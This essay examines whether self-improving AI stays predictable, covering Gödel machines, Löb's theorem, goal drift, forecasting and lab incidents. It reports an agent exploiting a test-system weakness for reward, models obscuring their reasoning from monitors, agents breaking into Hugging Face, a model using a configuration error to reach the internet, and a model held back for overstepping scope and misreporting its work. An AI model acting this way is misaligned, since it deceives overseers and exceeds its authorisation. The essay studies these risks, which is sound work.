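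### A system that judges its own changes

AI systems already do some of this judging. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains that developers train models by rewarding them for following a written set of principles, and that another AI usually evaluates whether they did. He considers the method very effective on average but brittle, because it relies on training that covers enough situations. He says the main challenge in automating AI research is keeping people involved in the improvement process.

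A system that judges its own changes can still be predictable. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, in which one part of the program works on a task while another searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Nobody could say in advance what the machine's code would look like after a year. But if its axioms, the assumptions its proofs start from, are true, every rewrite is an improvement by the machine's own objective.

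The drawback is that the machine might hardly ever change, and so plateau, because its standard of evidence is too strict. Even with true axioms, nobody knows how to prove that a new training method will produce a better language model, so a machine that required such a proof might keep its first version forever. The axioms also have to describe the machine's hardware and surroundings, and a false one could let it "prove" that a harmful change is good.

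Practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore rely on tests. A test can show that a change helped in the cases it covers, but a capable system may find a way around it. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown weakness in the testing system, used it to reach the original package, copied that into its answer and received a high reward. The reward was no evidence of skill at the task, even though the agent had not graded itself.

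The quality of the judge therefore seems to matter more than whether the judge is part of the system. A self-improving system judged by a sound proof checker would be more predictable than one judged by a human-written test that the system can cheat.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even perfect proofs run into a difficulty when a system builds a successor. Imagine a system that acts only after proving from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that uses the same rule and the same axioms. It can't check all of the successor's future actions one by one, for the same reason that a chess player can't foresee every move of a better player. It needs a general argument:

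1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. Anything that T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The system can't prove the second line. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that, for any statement P and any T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves ``if } T \text{ proves } P\text{, then } P\text{'', then } T \text{ proves } P$$

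Now let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove that all of its own proofs are right, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. So unless T is contradictory, it can't prove that all of its own proofs are right.

This applies only to proofs the older system hasn't seen. If the successor provides a finished proof, the older system can check it line by line and accept the result. But then the successor has to wait for the slower, older system before every action, which defeats much of the purpose of building it.

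Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). One way around it is to give the successor weaker axioms, because a stronger set can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Each successor then has to give the next one even weaker axioms. If the original system's axioms can be weakened ten times, it can approve a chain of ten successors, but the last of them can't approve another. That may be enough for a project with a known end, but not for a loop meant to continue indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to keep the chain going, though they said these only partly solved the underlying problem.

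Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a "logical inductor", a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Over time, it comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. Roughly, given the information that it would later assign a statement a probability of 90%, it would assign about 90% now. However, the program is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't cover any particular decision.

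Löb's theorem doesn't prevent today's laboratories from building better models, because the laboratories don't require proof that a model is safe. People also trust colleagues who reason much as they do, without such proof. The theorem rules out one kind of complete assurance, but a system can be reliable enough for most purposes without it.

### Goals that drift

Without complete assurance, each new version carries some risk, and small risks add up. Suppose a system respects a spending limit, and each new version keeps this property with a probability of 0.99, independently of the other steps. The chance that the property survives fifty steps is

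$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

After 200 steps, it is about 13%.

A June 2026 blog post, *When AI Builds Itself: Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift*, argues that this kind of compounding error is a more interesting risk than speed. Ord mentions a worse possibility, in which errors would not need to compound because a single AI system with bad goals deliberately corrupts all of its successors.

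The 61% figure depends on the risk staying at 1% no matter how many steps have already gone well. The table shows what can happen if the risk changes.

| Assumption | Chance that the system has the property after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step has a separate 1% risk | 61% |
| One training method in 100 destroys the property at once, and the others never do | 99% |
| The risk starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step | 17% |
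| Every step has a 1% risk, but engineers have a 50% chance of restoring a lost property at each later step | 98% |

In the second row, every step depends on whether the same method is sound, so if the property survives the first step, it survives later ones too. The risk could rise with each step, as in the third row, if each version is harder to check than the last or if a slightly damaged version is less careful in building its successor. Pachocki describes one way that damage could begin. After enough training on very hard goals, a model whose thoughts seem well-intentioned may learn to distort its reasoning to reach those goals.

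Alignment may also improve from one generation to the next. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is more likely to do what people would consider right, but this is a company's assessment of its own product.

Direct evidence about drift over many generations is scarce. Stroganov's longest run produced 101 versions of a prompt, but the model's weights never changed, so the run shows little about what would happen to goals if each version of a model trained the next.

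Drift can also be predictable. The blog post describes compounding errors as structured and predictable. Suppose each of 50 steps shifts a system's priorities by one unit. If all the shifts go in the same direction, the system ends up 50 units from where it started, but anyone who watched the first ten steps could have seen where it was heading. If each shift goes randomly one way or the other, the system typically ends up only about 7 units away, but nobody can say in advance on which side. The larger drift is probably more dangerous, even though it is easier to predict.

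### A pace that nobody can forecast

People might understand a system's goals and still be unable to say how fast it will improve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows why measuring the past can't settle this. Suppose the speed of improvement is some function f(A) of the system's current ability. The total time it needs to reach infinity has two parts:

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{A_{\text{now}}} \frac{dA}{f(A)} + \int_{A_{\text{now}}}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

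The first part is the time that has already passed, which is finite, so whether the total is finite depends only on the second part. Nobody can measure improvements that haven't happened yet, so even if two systems have identical records up to today, only one of them could go on to explode. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of f, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

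Ability can grow by a larger percentage every month without ever becoming infinite, so a striking record can also wrongly suggest that it soon will. If ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it is about 310 times its starting value after a year and keeps growing faster, but it always remains finite.

Forecasters can assume a growth equation, such as dA/dt = Aʳ, and estimate r from data. But near the threshold of r = 1, a small error in that estimate can reverse the long-term forecast.

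| Years | Ability if r = 0.95 | Ability if r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 87 | 315 |
| 10 | 3,325 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | infinite |

After one year the two curves are 5% apart, and measurements of AI ability are not precise enough to detect that difference. The uncertainty is larger for real AI research. The gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimate is either well below their threshold or slightly above it, depending on which published estimate of algorithmic progress one uses.

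Ord counts a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

His result gives little reason to doubt short-term forecasts. In the table, a forecaster who can't tell the two curves apart still gets the first year nearly right. The result also holds for slow growth, so the pace doesn't suddenly become unpredictable when a feedback loop reaches a certain strength. A faster loop makes the uncertainty arrive sooner. If everything in the table happened ten times as fast, the gap that opens after five years would open after six months, which leaves little time to write a law or build a power station.

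### Surprises while people still run the loop

All four problems could arise long before a system builds its successors alone. Some researchers think AI has already become hard to predict in important ways, although people still direct its development. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that it was getting harder to understand exactly how capable an AI system is. He described OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

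One reason Pachocki gives is that current methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. Another is that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, or how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

OpenAI has partly made up for this by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But Pachocki says the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers often have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out any reasoning.

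His statement carries some weight because he sees results that outsiders don't, and because the admission is awkward for a company that sells these models. The statement is mainly about what models can do and how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. Averages are easier to predict, and OpenAI can measure many abilities precisely once a model exists. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work.

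Models' behavior has been harder to get right than their test scores. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI never released that version and brought out GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

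OpenAI has also interrupted its training. In July, its agents broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then locked away the model's weights and delayed related training runs, Cybernews reports. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times.

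These events are mixed evidence about predictability. The agents did things that OpenAI had not intended and apparently had not expected, even without a closed loop of self-improvement. But OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's weakness before release and could stop training when it chose to. This suggests that OpenAI could still learn what a model does by testing it, even when it could not predict the behavior. It could lose that ability if new versions began to arrive faster than it could test them.

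### Whether a plateau would restore predictability

There is a good case that a system is easier to predict once it stops improving itself. If it stops changing, a four-week evaluation describes the system that people are using. With no new versions, its goals can't drift from one version to the next, and its rate of improvement is predictably zero. Testers can also keep adding cases for years, as engineers do with an old aircraft.

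A system on a plateau may still be changing. Suppose two successive versions are tested on the same 100 tasks and each solves 80. If the new version solves the 20 tasks that the old one failed but fails 20 that the old one solved, then 40 outcomes have changed although the score is the same. A user who relied on the system for one of the 20 newly failed tasks would not find it predictable.

Even a system that no longer changes can surprise people in situations nobody has tested, as the fixed version of KataGo did. Pachocki points out that AI systems' surroundings are also changing quickly, and that models now have to deal with a variety of other AIs. A model could pass every test in June and fail in December because it encountered a new kind of agent. A plateau can also end, as OpenAI's flat stretch in pretraining did, and the earlier test results would not apply to later models.

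A plateau would make the pace of improvement predictable for as long as it lasted. If the system had also converged, its performance on familiar tasks would be predictable too. Its specific actions would become easier to predict only slowly, as people gained experience with the same system.

People could also create a plateau on purpose. Ord's list of possible rules includes monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. A pause gives testers time to catch up, but its value depends on how they use that time. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that the company had not known about.

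### Reporting generation times

Outsiders would need to know how long each round of self-improvement takes to decide when such a pause is necessary. Ord suggests it may be good policy to require leading laboratories to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Separate figures make sense because the two times can differ greatly, and an average could hide the faster one.

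The reports could not settle whether growth would eventually explode, since they too would cover only a finite period. A laboratory might also define a "generation" in whatever way made its figures look best, so regulators would need a common definition. But the figures would show whether each generation was taking less time than the last, and regulators could easily use them to calculate how far testing lagged behind training. If pretraining took six months and reinforcement learning took one week, a four-week evaluation would finish well before the next pretrained model was ready, but reinforcement learning would have produced four newer versions in the meantime.
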